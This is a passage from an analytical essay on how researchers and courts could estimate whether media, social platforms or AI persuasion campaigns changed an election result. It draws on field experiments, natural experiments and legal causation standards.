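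Competition for attention can also make a trial exaggerate an effect. Suppose a platform promotes the posts of 50 candidates out of 100, and each gains 1,000 views at the expense of one of the others. A trial comparing the two groups would find a difference of 2,000 views per candidate, but if the platform promoted all 100, none of them would gain views.

Most chatbot trials add persuasion rather than remove it, so the Duolingo problem doesn't apply to them. Leaving out friends probably lowers their estimates, but leaving out the opposing campaign probably raises them, so a court shouldn't treat a trial's result as a minimum.

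### Meta's experiments in 2020

Much of this criticism targets experiments that Meta and outside academics ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, some of them saw less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, with such sources supplying 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the control group. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims.

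In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues tested removing posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and also found no effect on attitudes. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), calls the study good science but points out that it removed only about three of the roughly 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day.

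The control groups were also using an altered version of Facebook, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. This matters most for a companion experiment that compared the algorithm with a chronological feed. The paper on that experiment reported that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content, and suggested that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues reply that much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may have come from the temporary changes.

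Spillover was a problem in all these experiments because most of the participants' friends still had the normal feed. Meta's involvement has also drawn criticism. The company couldn't block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission", according to UTS.

Precision is also a problem for an election court, because an experiment can find "no measurable effect" even when the real effect is large enough to change who wins. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If voters' preferences between two candidates formed a bell curve centred on the dividing line, a shift of that size would move nearly 5% of voters across it. Changing the result of the invented election would take only half of one percent, or a shift of about 0.0125 standard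 deviations. The experiment would have needed very roughly two million participants to detect a shift that small.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that the Duolingo problem is real. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, without X's cooperation. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

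Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, though party loyalty didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards.

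The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose the chronological feed react differently from people who don't. Only about a quarter of participants had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and similar characteristics didn't account for the asymmetry, but they couldn't rule out personality.

Still, the result is a reason for caution about evidence from withdrawal experiments. They measure what happens when an influence stops, whereas a but-for test concerns what would have happened if the influence had never existed. Even if switching off a platform's algorithm changes nobody's mind, the algorithm could still have swayed an election if its earlier effects lasted.

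### How a shared model can affect the control group

Two people who have never met can influence each other if the same AI system learns from both. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed to a randomly chosen 10% of users. These users used the app 14.75% more late at night during the campaign week, and 3.6% more eight weeks later. The researchers think the recommendation algorithm learned from their reactions that they wanted more celebrity videos and similar entertainment.

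That algorithm also served the control group. If what it learned changed their feeds too, the true effect was larger than the measured one. Luo and colleagues argue that this could have happened but didn't measure it.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence from a test in which a large recommendation system promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. In the control countries, people engaged more with that content if their country's viewing habits before the test had overlapped more with those of the treated countries. This suggests that data from the treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere. The resulting bias in the estimated effect needn't be towards zero, because one algorithm may benefit more from the other's data.

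Some chatbots may have the same problem. If a company retrains a model on its users' conversations, a campaign that floods the model with messages could change the answers other people receive. An experiment that compared users of the same model would not detect a change that reached all of them.

### Randomising towns instead of people

One solution is to randomise whole groups, such as towns or online communities. If people mainly influence others in their own town, most spillover stays inside it and counts towards the measured effect. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, social media companies have long used a version of this in product tests, assigning each cluster of connected users to the same condition. Researchers have also randomised municipalities and Reddit discussion groups.

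Researchers can learn more by varying the share of people treated. In a hypothetical experiment, they randomly assign towns to have an AI contact none, a quarter, or three quarters of their voters. The town totals come from official counts, and the other figures come from surveys.

| Voters contacted | A's vote among contacted voters | A's vote among the rest | A's vote in the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
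| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 53% | 51% | 51.5% |
| 75% | 55% | 53% | 54.5% |

In each treated town, support for A is two points higher among contacted voters than among their uncontacted neighbours, and an ordinary trial would report that difference as the effect. Multiplying it by the share of voters contacted gives a gain of 0.5 points in towns where a quarter were contacted and 1.5 points where three quarters were. The real gains are three times as large, at 1.5 and 4.5 points. Comparison with the untouched towns reveals this, because they show how people vote when none of their neighbours have heard from the AI. If the campaign had caused a backlash, A's support among uncontacted voters would have fallen below 50%.

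The drawback is that there are far fewer towns than people. Suppose an experiment covers a million voters in 200 towns of 5,000, and just 1% of the variation in how people vote is between towns. The formula for the effective sample size is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of voters, *m* is the number in each town and *ρ* is the share of variation between towns. It gives about 20,000, so the million voters provide only as much information as 20,000 people randomised one by one. Adjusting for each town's previous election results would help. Towns also leak, because people commute, have relatives elsewhere and use the same national platforms. The test analysed by Brennan and colleagues seems to have leaked even between countries.

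### From many towns to one election

A town experiment estimates an average effect, and the disputed campaign's effect may have been larger or smaller. Suppose that experiments in many elections found that campaigns like the one for A add 0.8 points to a candidate's margin on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between elections, and that A won by one point. An average campaign would not have changed the result. If the effects follow a bell curve, though, about a third of such campaigns add more than one point, so there is roughly a one in three chance that this one was decisive. A court would need evidence about this particular campaign to reach a more certain answer.

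Comparing towns also misses anything that affects all of them at once. Menzel (2025), in *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium*, shows that what researchers measure in a network experiment can depend on which people are selected by chance. He also gives examples of society-wide influences that no statistical method can recover from a single experiment. If AI messages in half the towns caused a national scandal, the news would change votes in the other half too. The difference between the two halves would not include the scandal's effect, and researchers would have no otherwise identical country without the scandal for comparison.

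## What can observational studies show about real elections?

Researchers can rarely choose which voters a real campaign reaches, but they can sometimes study cases where an accident determined it. Suppose one town got a television channel early because of a contract between two companies, and a similar town got it late. Researchers can then compare how the two towns voted, almost as if the channel had been assigned at random. Such a natural experiment covers real votes and includes most of the spillover within each town. Studies of this kind have found that television and social media shifted enough votes to decide a close election. Nobody appears to have published one on persuasive AI.

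### Fox News, town by town

The conservative cable channel Fox News launched in October 1996 and had reached about a fifth of American towns by the November 2000 presidential election. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 towns. Whether a town had the channel depended partly on its cable company. AT&T Broadband offered it in 32.5% of the towns it served, but Adelphia, which had signed a late agreement with Fox, offered it in only 7.5%. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it.

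This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without Fox News the votes in both groups of towns would have changed by the same amount, even if the groups voted differently at the start. Nobody can check that directly, but DellaVigna and Kaplan repeated the analysis for 1988–92 and 1992–96, before the channel could have had an effect. They found no false "effect" in those years, as they would have if the towns that later got Fox News had already been turning Republican faster than the others.

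An earlier draft of the paper found no effect, so the choice of data and method can matter a great deal. But Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) later used a new dataset and found an effect about the same size as the paper's final estimate.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide, or 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, and call this "likely to have been decisive". George W. Bush became president because he won Florida by 537 votes. An effect of 0.15 points there would have been equivalent to switching about 8,700 of the 5.8 million votes for the two main candidates, changing the gap between them by about 17,000. Florida may not have been typical, but even if the effect there was only a tenth of that size, Bush would have lost without it. An average across thousands of towns can therefore support a but-for claim about one election if the margin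 is small enough.

### A Russian channel and a Texan festival

Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, found much larger effects in Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. Only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and turnout by 3.8 points, and raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points.

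Enikolopov and colleagues had to assume that, among places with similar measured characteristics, which ones received NTV's signal was a matter of chance. If NTV's transmitters mostly served cities that already disliked the government, for reasons missing from the data, the researchers would have mistaken existing opinion for the channel's effect. They could partly check for this using a survey that had asked people a month before the election how they intended to vote. They found that NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition even after taking those intentions into account.

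NTV had less effect on people with other sources of political news, just as Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels. A slanted chatbot might likewise have the most effect on people who get little political information elsewhere.

Twitter was harder to study because anybody with an internet connection could join. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz used the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Twitter became popular. Counties where more people joined because of the festival still had more users years later. Statisticians call the festival an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing how much people are exposed.

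The method fails if the festival's early adopters came from counties that would have turned against Donald Trump anyway. Fujiwara and colleagues found that the number of early adopters was unrelated to how counties had voted before Twitter existed. This makes the problem less likely, but Trump was an unusual candidate, and earlier elections can't show how those counties would have reacted to him without Twitter.

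One study concluded that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2016 and 2020. Bocconi University's *How Twitter Takes Votes Away*, which describes an earlier draft of the study, reports that doubling the number of Twitter users in a county would have lowered Trump's 2016 vote share by about two percentage points. This estimate is for the platform as a whole, so a covert campaign for Trump could still have won him votes there even if Twitter reduced his vote overall.

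### The persuasion rate

The effect on a town's vote depends on how many people watched as well as on how persuasive the programmes were. To separate the two, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of exposed people who changed their action, among those who would not have taken it anyway. For a campaign to raise turnout, the rate is

*f* = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) / (*e* × (1 − *t*₀)),

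where *t*₁ is turnout in the group the campaign targeted, *t*₀ is turnout in a comparison group it left alone, and *e* is the share of the targeted group it actually reached.

DellaVigna and Kaplan apply this to an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, in which canvassers went from door to door before the 1998 election:

1. Turnout was 46.3% in the targeted group and 42.2% in the comparison group, a difference of 4.1 points.
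2. The canvassers reached only 27% of the targeted group, so the effect on the people they reached was 4.1/0.27, or about 15.2 points.
3. Of those people, 57.8% would not have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore 15.2/57.8, or about 26%.

The persuasion rate for Fox News was 3% to 8% when the audience included everyone who remembered watching the channel in the past week, and 11% to 28% when it included only people whose viewing diaries showed at least half an hour in a week. The effect on the vote is the same in both calculations because it comes from election returns. An expert who knows how many votes a campaign moved can therefore answer a but-for question without a persuasion rate. Calculating votes from a persuasion rate requires using the same definition of exposure as the study that produced the rate.

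In the invented election, the AI campaign reached 500,000 voters and needed to switch more than 20,000 of them. If half already supported A, it had to persuade more than 8% of the other 250,000. Eight percent is the top of the range for Fox News on the broader measure of its audience, and some of those viewers had been able to watch the channel for years.

### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

Most campaigns don't provide a natural experiment. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, instead followed the same voters over time to study whether Russia's interference affected the 2016 election, a question American intelligence agencies had declined to assess. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted.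 The researchers collected the posts of every account these people followed and identified those from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts.

About 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian posts. But 1% of the people in the study accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

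Eady and colleagues found no sign that people with more Russian posts in their feeds moved towards Trump. They estimated that exposure reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

To win, Hillary Clinton would have needed to take Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania from Trump, whose largest margin in the three was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. At the top of the interval, a shift of 0.78 points would change the gap between the candidates by about 1.6 points among Twitter users. Because they were about 21% of American adults, the gap across the whole electorate would change by only about a third of a point, which is less than Trump's margin in Wisconsin. The posts therefore probably didn't decide the election, provided that the estimate is unbiased, Wisconsin was typical and Twitter users didn't sway other people.

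The first of those conditions is doubtful. Nobody assigned the posts at random, so people who saw many of them may have been changing their minds for other reasons. The researchers also knew only which posts appeared in each person's feed, not which ones the person read. The Russian accounts were already active when YouGov did its first survey, so any votes they had won by then would not count as a change.

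The study also covered only one platform and left out Facebook, which estimated that 126 million people could have seen Russian content on its site. On 17 of 18 measures of political attitudes, the researchers could rule out relationships with exposure larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but a much smaller shift could change who wins.

In a summary, Eady and colleagues' research centre says that the Russian accounts "didn't change attitudes or voting behavior". This is a stronger claim than the paper makes. Eady and colleagues report no evidence of a meaningful relationship and warn that their estimates may not be causal. They also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked.

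### Was AI's effect on the 2024 elections overstated?

Before the many national elections of 2024, some commentators predicted that generative AI would cause chaos. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that these predictions were wrong and that AI mattered far less than familiar problems such as politicians' willingness to lie.

Their main reason is that persuading large numbers of voters is hard with any technology. Voters may have held their loyalties since childhood, and a new message competes with everything else they see. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections, in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only minimal effects.

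This is a strong case against the more dramatic predictions, but it can't show that AI changed no result. An average effect of zero across experiments is compatible with one campaign switching half of one percent of voters. Most of the evidence also concerns advertisements and canvassing. Simon and Altay wrote before several of the largest chatbot experiments appeared, including the one in which Chen and colleagues found that conversations outperformed a campaign advertisement. Their argument about reach has held up better. Even when Velez and colleagues did all they could to make their chatbot raise its topic, 40% of users never encountered it.

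Reviews of the 2024 elections mostly report a lack of evidence that AI changed the results. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, notes that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in countries including Britain and France. The same article describes a robocall in New Hampshire that used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage up to 20,000 people from voting. The call is well documented, but that doesn't establish how many of those people stayed at home. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the feared catastrophe didn't happen but warn against mistaking this for stability.

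### What $187 million bought in 2026

AI was far more visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In September, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) identified at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI. By October the project had found 220, with $137 million spent on them, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the videos didn't disclose the use of AI. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

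These figures measure activity. Campaigns paid the $187 million to promote the advertisements, and they would probably have spent much of it promoting conventional ones if AI had not been available. The effect of using AI is therefore the difference in effect between an AI-made advertisement and the one it replaced, which might be zero if the AI only replaced stock footage in the background.

Comparing spending with results wouldn't reveal the effect either, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race. A party could spend heavily on AI advertisements in the districts it most feared losing and still lose many of those districts, even if every advertisement gained it votes.

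Surveys disagree about how many voters AI reached, partly because they count different things as exposure. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a survey for a foundation run by political consultants, in which about 40% of respondents had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Estimates of the Fox News audience also depend on what counts as exposure.

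No published study appears to have estimated how many votes the advertisements, the chatbots or the campaigns' AI text messages moved.

### Accidents that could reveal AI's effect

AI services change and fail in ways that could provide natural experiments.

| Accident | Comparison | Main assumption | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot goes offline before an election | Its users and users of rival chatbots, before and after | The two groups' views would otherwise have changed alike | Users switch to a rival, or were persuaded weeks earlier |
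| A company launches an AI feature in some areas first | Changes in the vote in early and late areas | The areas' votes would otherwise have changed alike | The company starts where people are younger or richer |
| A new version gives different political answers | Users' views just before and just after the change | Nothing else changed at that moment | Important news breaks on the same day |
| Answers are worse in one language | Speakers of two languages, before and after the company fixes the problem | The difference between the groups would otherwise have stayed the same | The groups follow different news |

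Chatbots sometimes change their behaviour suddenly. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. If researchers had already been surveying Grok's users every day, they could have checked whether opinions about South Africa changed when the claims began.

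Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used timing in a similar way, but to study how an event changed conversations. Just after the Associated Press declared Trump the winner of the presidential election on 6 November 2024, Americans' political conversations with ChatGPT contained more opinions and more emotional language. Conversations in other countries showed no comparable change, which helped to rule out a worldwide cause, such as an update to the chatbot.

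Bode and Groome describe tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University in which chatbots' accuracy on questions about when, where and how to vote was mostly 92% to 95%, but was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If a company fixed its Spanish answers shortly before an election, researchers could test whether turnout among Spanish speakers rose relative to everyone else's. Simply comparing the two groups' turnout would not be enough, because the groups differ in many other ways.

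The effects may be too small for these methods to detect. Suppose a slanted chatbot discussed the election with 8% of voters, half of them did not already support its favoured candidate, and it persuaded 5% of that half. It would have switched 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.2% of all voters. That is half the smallest estimate of Fox News's effect, which researchers needed data from thousands of towns to detect. It would still change the gap between two candidates by 0.4 percentage points.

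### Why private conversations are harder to study

Eady and colleagues could reconstruct people's Twitter feeds because the posts were public. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and usually only the user and the company have a copy. Researchers can't reliably recreate the answer later, because it depends on the earlier conversation, the hidden instructions and the model version, which the company may have withdrawn.

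Zu analysed 4.3 million public conversations, 3.9% of which included political content. They come from people who agreed to share their data in return for access to ChatGPT, visitors to a site for comparing models, and users who published their own chats. None of these groups is representative of voters, and only the first collection records both time and place. Bode and Groome report another analysis in which the political share was between 5% and 18%, so this figure depends on the sample and the definition of political content.

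Researchers could instead ask members of a survey panel to donate their chat histories. But people with embarrassing chats might refuse, and if 8% of a panel of 3,000 had asked a chatbot about the election, only about 240 people would have relevant chats to donate.

### Which records researchers need

To estimate an AI campaign's effect on votes, researchers would ideally have four kinds of record:

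- Exposure logs, which record who received what and when. If they include rough locations, researchers can match them to local election results.
- A version history with the date of every change to the model, its hidden instructions or its ranking rules. Otherwise, nobody knows which dates to compare.
- A random sample of conversations, with names removed, because the instructions alone don't reveal how often a chatbot raised a subject or what it told people.
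- A panel of voters whom researchers began surveying before the campaign started. Voters can't reliably reconstruct their earlier opinions once they know the result.

Companies hold the first three, but in the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to such data. Researchers can study publicly accessible material, such as posts and view counts. Those vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. In principle, they could request exposure logs or records of algorithm changes.

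The article applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). It may cover a chatbot built into one of these services, but it covers a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates that chatbot too. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Privacy law also limits what researchers can do with personal conversations.

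A losing candidate can't use Article 40 to gather evidence for a lawsuit, because vetted access is only for research. Researchers are also unlikely to get and analyse the data before an election court's deadline for ruling, which is seven days in Latvia.

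## Which standards would the same evidence meet?

Logs can show how many people an AI campaign reached, and experiments can show how much such messages persuade people, but estimating the number of votes changed requires multiplying the two. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots. It follows the political scientist John Zaller in splitting persuasion into two steps, because a voter has to receive a message before accepting it.

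### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and his co-authors used this method to compare the costs of AI persuasion and ordinary campaigning. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later, and they used that figure to estimate costs. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

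| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05. The estimate for ordinary campaigning is $100 per persuaded voter, based on YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

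The comparison depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that chatbots would be as persuasive in real life as in the experiment, while videos would keep only 1% of their effect. That 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts they had surveyed, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating what chatbots can do. They also count people as "persuaded voters" if they came to support a tuition policy, whether or not they voted differently.

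Their caveat about reach is better supported. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If a campaign showed that advertisement to all four million voters in the invented election, it would get about 35,000 such conversations at the same response rate. With an effect of 5 percentage points, those conversations would persuade about 1,800 people, less than a tenth of the 20,000 switches needed to overturn A's lead.

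Newer models have probably lowered the cost. When Chen, Kalla and Le tested later chatbots on the same tuition question in 2026, the immediate effect was about 20 points instead of 13. If the same share of that effect lasted, the cost would fall to between $31 and $48. Nobody appears to have published an updated estimate.

Wider use could matter more, because a campaign that works through a chatbot people already use doesn't have to pay to find them. Computing cost only about five cents per conversation, or $1 per persuaded voter if the conversations worked as well as in the experiment. They would probably work less well, since the covert arguments Velez and colleagues tested over eight weeks moved people by only about one point. The effect also depends heavily on the chatbot's instructions. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), explicitly telling a model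 to argue for one side added 10.6 percentage points to its effect, compared with letting it discuss the subject naturally.

### The full calculation

Suppose the covert campaign for A reached many voters by hiding its instructions in a popular chatbot. A beat B by 40,000 votes out of four million. The chatbot's logs contain conversations with 800,000 voters in which it argued for A. The best estimate is that this moved a net 2% of them from B to A, with a standard error of one percentage point. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the campaign didn't affect turnout.

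1. The estimated number of switches is 800,000 × 0.02 = 16,000.
2. The standard error is 800,000 × 0.01 = 8,000 switches.
3. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the campaign decided the result only if it caused more than 40,000/2 = 20,000 switches.
4. The estimate is 4,000 short of that, which is 4,000/8,000 = 0.5 standard errors.
5. In a bell curve, about 31% of the area lies more than 0.5 standard errors above the centre.

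The probability that the campaign decided the election is therefore about 31%.

Step 5 assumes that nothing else is known about how well such campaigns work. Suppose earlier research suggested that they typically move a net 1% of the people they reach, with a standard error of one point. Giving both sources equal weight would lower the estimate to 1.5%, its standard error to about 0.7 points, and the probability to 8%. An expert who still reports 31% has chosen to ignore the earlier research and should explain why.

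### One estimate, eight tests

The table applies each test to the same campaign. "Arguable" means that a competent lawyer could defend either answer.

| Test | Does the evidence meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More people exposed than the margin | Yes, but this proves little | 800,000 is 20 times 40,000, and would be even if nobody had changed their vote |
| Austria: the breach "could have" influenced the result | Yes on effect, but the claim probably fails | A changed result is possible, but private persuasion is not a breach |
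| Germany: a specific possibility that is "not far-fetched" | Arguable | 31% is not remote, but the campaign must have broken electoral law |
| More likely than not that the result changed | No | 31% is below 50% |
| But-for, on the best estimate | No | Without 16,000 switches, A still wins by 8,000 |
| Material contribution | Arguable | The campaign probably supplied much of A's lead, but this harms B only if it changed the winner |
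| Lost chance | Arguable | B may have lost a 31% chance of victory, but courts have allowed such claims mainly in medical and contract cases |
| Doubled risk | No | The relative risk is about 1.4 |

New York judges have rejected the reasoning in the first row. In *Ippolito v. Power*, Judge Breitel quoted an earlier ruling under which courts will not overturn an election on "a mere mathematical possibility" when all the probabilities point the other way.

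When officials break the counting rules, Austria's Constitutional Court requires only that the breach could have changed the result. In *Some Statistics concerning the Austrian Presidential Election 2016*, Neuwirth and Schachermayer (2016) calculated how likely it was that Norbert Hofer had lost the presidency because postal votes were mishandled. They used the 106 districts without proven breaches to work out how Hofer's postal votes usually related to his votes at polling stations, then predicted his true postal vote in the 11 affected districts. Officials had counted 34,479 postal votes for him in those 11 districts, and he needed 49,911 there to win overall. The probability that he had truly received enough to win was about 1.3 in 10 billion.

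A figure that small depends on the extreme edge of a bell curve, where models are least reliable. But even if the true probability were a million times higher, it would be only about 1 in 7,500. The court had already held that likelihood was the wrong criterion and annulled the election. Under Austrian law, then, a tiny chance that a counting error changed the result was enough to annul an election, while a 31% chance would probably not help someone challenging a private AI campaign. The answer might be different if a ministry had run the campaign, because the court said that official information must never amount to "disinformation by the state" that affects how people vote.

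The German test is easier to apply to a probability. The Federal Constitutional Court found that errors could have changed who won in two Berlin constituencies because the margins equalled only 26% and 27% of the number of people who hadn't voted. By comparison, it doesn't look far-fetched that an AI campaign could have changed a result if it needed to switch the votes of just over 2.5% of the people it reached. But the challenger would still have to find an electoral rule that covers hidden instructions in a chatbot.

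The "more likely than not" standard of proof and the "but-for" causal test give the same answer here. If the uncertainty in the estimate follows a bell curve, the probability that there were more than 20,000 switches passes 50% exactly when the best estimate passes 20,000.

The doubled-risk test gives the same answer once the result is known. A won, and would have had a 69% chance of winning without the campaign, so the relative risk is 1/0.69, or about 1.4. It would exceed 2 only if A's chance of winning without the campaign were below 50%, which is the same as saying that the campaign more likely than not decided the result.

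The evidence looks strongest under the material contribution standard. The probability that the campaign switched more than 2,000 voters, enough to account for a tenth of A's lead, is about 96%. But B would have a good case only if courts treated a winning margin the way they treat industrial lung disease, where an employer can be liable for dust that materially contributed to a worker's illness.

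All eight answers compare the campaign with no campaign. If the only breach was failing to say that an AI was talking, the evidence is much weaker. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly had the chatbot present itself as a human or an AI. The total effect was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the estimated difference between the two versions was 0.00 (standard error 0.033). Even the largest plausible difference would be less than a fifth of the total effect. That would be fewer than 3,200 of the 16,000 switches in the invented election, so A would have won anyway.

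### Why the answer is no longer 17%

Before the vote, a forecast gave a 17% probability that, if A won, switching 16,000 voters to A would have decided the result. Switching that many voters adds 0.8 points to A's margin. The 17% is an average over all of A's possible victories in the forecast, including many by three or four points, in which 0.8 points would make no difference.

The official count rules out most of those possibilities. A won by exactly one point, and the campaign is more likely to have changed the result in a race that close. If A had won by two points, the chance that the same campaign changed the result would have been only about 0.1%.

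Unlike the forecasters, who didn't know how people would vote, the court knows the vote totals. Its remaining uncertainty is about how many votes the campaign moved. If the court learned that the number was exactly 16,000, the probability would drop from 31% to zero.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

| What changes | Estimated switches (standard error) | Must exceed | Probability that the campaign was decisive |
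|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16,000 (8,000) | 20,000 | 31% |
| The effect is 2.5% | 20,000 (8,000) | 20,000 | 50% |
| The effect is 3% | 24,000 (8,000) | 20,000 | 69% |
| The margin is 20,000 votes | 16,000 (8,000) | 10,000 | 77% |
| The margin is 80,000 votes | 16,000 (8,000) | 40,000 | 0.1% |
| The campaign reached only 600,000 voters | 12,000 (6,000) | 20,000 | 9% |
| The standard error is half a point | 16,000 (4,000) | 20,000 | 16% |
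| The standard error is two points | 16,000 (16,000) | 20,000 | 40% |

At the original margin, the campaign more likely than not decided the election only if its estimated effect is above 2.5%. The best estimate is 2%, so the campaign more likely than not didn't decide it, but an estimate just over half a percentage point higher would reverse that verdict.

Present studies can't measure persuasion that finely. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, with opinion evenly divided, a standard error of one point requires about 5,000 people per group. Telling 2% from 2.5% with reasonable confidence requires a standard error of about a quarter of a point. That would take about 80,000 people per group, or 160,000 in total, about twice as many as in the largest chatbot experiment so far.

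Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce the number of people needed, but it wouldn't show whether people in a paid study respond like voters in a real campaign. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the gains for candidates ranged from 1.4 points for Trump to 7.2 for Poilievre. An expert who had to choose one of those results to estimate the effect in a new election could easily be wrong by far more than half a point.

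The number of people reached matters just as much. If a quarter of the 800,000 were foreigners or fake accounts, the probability would fall from 31% to 9%. The expert also has to use the same definition of "reached" when estimating the effect per person and when counting the people. More than 100 times as many people saw the paid advertisement on Meta as had a proper conversation with the chatbot, so multiplying the effect of a conversation by the number who saw the advertisement would greatly overstate the total effect.

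The standard error doesn't account for other people's reactions. If every four voters who switched persuaded one more, the estimate would rise to 20,000 and the probability to 50%. If exposure of the campaign led 4,000 other voters to switch from A to B, the probability would be 16%.

In the last row of the table, doubling the standard error raises the probability from 31% to 40%, even though the evidence is worse. When the best estimate falls short of what the challenger needs, a less precise estimate makes it more likely that the true effect is large enough. A challenger who only has to show a possibility could therefore gain from a poor study. A court can guard against this by assessing the quality of the evidence before considering what probability it supports.

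### What an expert could do with the model

A judge considered a statistical model of this kind after the 2004 election for governor of Washington State. Christine Gregoire beat Dino Rossi by 129 votes out of 2.8 million. According to an opposing expert's *Report on the 2004 Washington Gubernatorial Election*, Rossi's side claimed that 1,183 ballots were invalid and had changed the result. Many came from people who had lost the right to vote because of a felony conviction. Rossi's experts, Anthony Gill and Jonathan Katz, didn't know how these people had voted, so they assumed that illegal voters had split between the candidates in the same proportions as other voters in their precinct.

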